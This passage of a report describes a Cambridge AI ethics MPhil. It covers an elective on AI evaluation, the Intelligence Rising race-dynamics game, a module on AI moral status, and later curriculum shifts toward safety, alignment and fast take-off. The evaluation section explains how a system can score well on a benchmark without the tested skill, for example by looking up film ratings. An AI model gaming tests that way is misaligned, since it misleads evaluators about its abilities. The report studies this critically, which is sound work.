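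Burden calls the size limit a capability and the percentage a performance. He wants evaluators to measure capabilities, though he admits that this is harder. Evaluators can't observe a capability directly, so they have to infer it from many results. To do that, they must first understand what makes a task difficult, which may not match human ideas of difficulty. Burden asks what to make of a chess computer that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur.

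A system can also score well on a test without having the skill it is meant to measure. Burden's example is HELM, a large benchmark for language models that he considers one of the better ones. HELM used English film reviews to test whether a model can tell positive writing from negative. A program could do well by identifying the film and looking up its average rating online, without working out whether the review itself was positive. HELM partly guards against this by including reviews slightly altered to reverse their verdict. The program would get many of these wrong because the film's rating stays the same. But even if a model does judge the reviews by their content, its success is weak evidence that it can judge other kinds of writing, such as complaints to a hospital.

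Burden borrows a comparison from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined "Chmess", a game that differs from chess in only a few rules. In Burden's view, developers often build systems that are excellent at Chmess and then announce that the systems are good at chess. Leaderboards make this worse because they reward a higher score whether or not the underlying skill has improved.

Adding more tasks does not solve the problem for very general systems. If tasks vary in three ways, with ten possibilities for each, there are 1,000 combinations to test, and if they vary in six ways, there are a million. A chatbot's users can vary their requests in far more ways than that, so evaluators need a method for predicting results on tasks they have never tried.

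Burden also criticises the search for "dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to write malicious software. He points out that people can use the same programming skill to attack or defend a computer system, and that having an ability is weak evidence that a system will use it. He would prefer to study the circumstances that lead to dangerous behaviour. This is a good argument about what a system will do unprompted, but it is less convincing about misuse, because a criminal can supply the motive the system lacks, so its abilities matter a great deal.

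According to the University of Cambridge, Joseph Fennell named Burden's elective among the teaching that had prepared him for careers in policy, evaluation or auditing. His account also confirms that the elective ran. Intelligence Rising and the robot rights module have no such confirmation, and CFI may have cancelled either for lack of students.

### Intelligence Rising

Belfield and Avin planned to spend three of their four weeks on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players run governments and technology companies while AI becomes more powerful. The game is older than the MPhil. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) described it after two years of development and more than 30 events.

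In the early versions, players chose their roles and could try almost anything, and a facilitator decided what happened. In one Cambridge game, the three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income and China preparing to found a small city on Mars. Somebody had also reportedly built artificial general intelligence, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

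Such varied games were hard to compare. The designers then developed a version with more rules and eight fixed roles:

| Organisation | Players |
|---|---|
| US government | President; secretary of defense |
| Chinese government | President; minister of national defense |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | Chief executive; head of the AI lab |
| Tencent, a Chinese technology company | Chief executive; head of the AI lab |

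Each turn, the players negotiate and then choose public and secret actions. Every organisation has limited AI "talent" (skilled researchers and engineers), which it can assign to research that unlocks more advanced technologies or to products that use the technologies it already has. The team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. If only a six meant success, for example, one die would give a 17% chance and four dice a 52% chance. A company that wants to be first therefore has a reason to take people off other work.

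The game also has a measure of global instability called "world chaos". It covers the harmful side effects of AI, including the possibility that excitement about the technology distracts governments from inequality or climate change. When play ends, the facilitator reveals any secrets, and the players discuss what surprised them and which of the facilitator's decisions they disagree with.

A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, said that online players tended to lose interest or answer emails, so the team preferred to run it in person. If the Cambridge elective had six hours of classes over four weeks, as Miri Zilka's did, three weeks of classes would have totalled four and a half hours, about enough for one game.

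*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. In the games, technology companies generally ended up in a race. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The facilitators also concluded that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and expected problems such as misinformation and bias to arrive well before very powerful AI.

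These findings are weaker evidence about real governments than about the game. The designers made talent scarce partly to create conflict, so it is unsurprising that players raced. The facilitators also influenced the outcomes they later reported. Avin and colleagues defend the game by citing research on real conflicts, in which people who acted out the roles predicted the decisions much better than people who only imagined being in the other side's place. But researchers could check those predictions against what had happened, and nobody can yet do that for a game about AI in the 2030s.

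The weakness matters less in a classroom. A student who plays a company's chief executive can see why someone might promise caution to a president and then speed up the research, even if the game gives little evidence of how likely this is. Belfield and Avin set aside the fourth week to discuss what such an exercise can teach about international governance, which gave students a chance to raise these objections.

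### Robot rights and digital minds

Shevlin's elective was about what people might owe to AI, and mainly about when, if ever, a machine would be a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, students were to learn the main philosophical theories and ask whether they apply to any existing or foreseeable AI system.

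Whether a machine counts as a moral patient can depend on the theory used. If only beings that can feel pleasure or pain are moral patients, a robot that plans well but feels nothing is not one. If having goals of one's own is enough, the robot might qualify. People who get this wrong might mistreat a being that can suffer, or give up something important for a machine that feels nothing.

The moral status of AI has since become more prominent in CFI's publicity. By autumn 2026, the programme's website listed "Digital Minds and the Moral Status of AI" as one of nine subject areas, covering AI welfare and whether an AI system could be a legal person. One of the five questions CFI used to introduce the degree was what people owe digital minds, if any exist.

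### The missing law

In April 2024, Fennell warned future applicants that the course had little taught content on law or regulation. He thought this was understandable because governments were still writing the rules, and guessed the course might include more as new laws arrived.

The European Parliament approved the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, on 13 March 2024, after that year's electives had finished. He mistakenly thought that it had won approval eight months before his course began. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, approved the Act on 21 May. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages.

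The correct dates support his explanation, since there was no final Act to teach. But the European Commission had published a draft in April 2021, and laws on data protection and discrimination already applied to many uses of AI. CFI could have offered an elective on law in 2023–24, and the lack of one probably had as much to do with who was available to teach as with the unfinished Act. Although Intelligence Rising, a game about rival powers, can show students why a treaty is hard to agree, it did not fill the gap because it does not teach them to read a statute.

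### The 2026 description

CFI's website for the programme in autumn 2026 gave risk and governance much more space. The table compares it with the electives offered in 2023–24.

| Subject | Elective in 2023–24 | On the 2026 website |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Burden's elective | Capability tests, benchmarks, auditing, and measuring bias and fairness |
| International affairs | Intelligence Rising | Competition between great powers, AI-enabled weapons, treaty design |
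| Moral status of AI | Shevlin's elective | AI welfare, machine consciousness, legal personhood |
| Law and regulation | None | The EU AI Act, rules for particular industries, the politics of technical standards |
| Catastrophic risk | None of its own | Catastrophic and existential risk, alignment, human oversight |

Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also lists a stream in AI safety and governance, which includes forecasting and the risks of a "fast take-off", where AI improves so quickly, perhaps because AI systems are doing much of the research, that governments have little time to react. For example, a treaty that took five years to negotiate would be of little use if the important changes happened within a year.

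The five subjects in the table account for five of the nine subject areas on the website, compared with three of the eight electives in 2023–24. This suggests a shift in emphasis, but the two counts are not directly comparable because a subject area is not a module, and CFI does not say how many hours each area receives. The remaining areas still include AI and culture, and the effects of race, gender and colonial history.

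CFI also advertises simulated negotiations on international AI governance, followed by discussion of what happened and why. This closely resembles the game Intelligence Rising, which CFI may still use but does not name on its website. Other simulations deal with crises inside organisations and decisions under uncertainty.

The University's official learning outcomes changed in the same direction. In April 2024, the University expected graduates to take a critical view of the ethical problems that AI causes and to be able to contribute to research on AI governance. The outcomes at that time did not mention safety or risk.

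The version for students starting in October 2027 lists evaluation, risk assessment, safety and regulation, alongside justice and policy, as examples of research the course will equip students for. The university now wants students to consider possible long-term as well as near-term consequences, and it names law, economics and public policy among the disciplines that inform the course. Governance appears in both versions, so the main additions are safety, risk and law.

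The University seems to have introduced the new wording in the summer or early autumn of 2026, since its description had hardly changed between May 2024 and May 2026. Applicants for the first four intakes would have seen a description that said much less about safety.

### What students have actually been taught

The teaching may have changed before the description did, or it may not yet match the description. CFI does not appear to have published a list of modules or readings for any year after 2023–24, and it warns on its website that modules and emphases vary. The University now says that the programme "has covered" safety and evaluation. Burden's elective is evidence of this for the first year, but there is no similar evidence that later students had classes on alignment, fast take-off or the EU AI Act.

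Safety was part of the course before it entered the official description. Jai Patel wrote in May 2024 that the first students had built a shared vocabulary "rooted in AI ethics and safety", and he hoped that later students would help reduce catastrophic risks. He went on to the UK AI Safety Institute, so he may have noticed this side of the course more than his classmates did.

Applicants who want to specialise in AI risk should ask CFI which electives ran in the past year and who taught them. Even four electives on safety and governance would provide only 24 hours of classes, so students would have to learn most of the subject through reading, essays and supervisions.

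The published material describes training in research and policy rather than in building or repairing AI systems. CFI promises research skills in safety and risk assessment, but its recommended technical module aims only to give students an intuition for how AI works. Someone who wants to make a model safer by changing how it learns would need to learn the necessary programming and mathematics elsewhere. Students who already have technical skills can use them, as Raphael Hernandes did in the first year, because CFI accepts experiments as well as philosophical arguments in essays.
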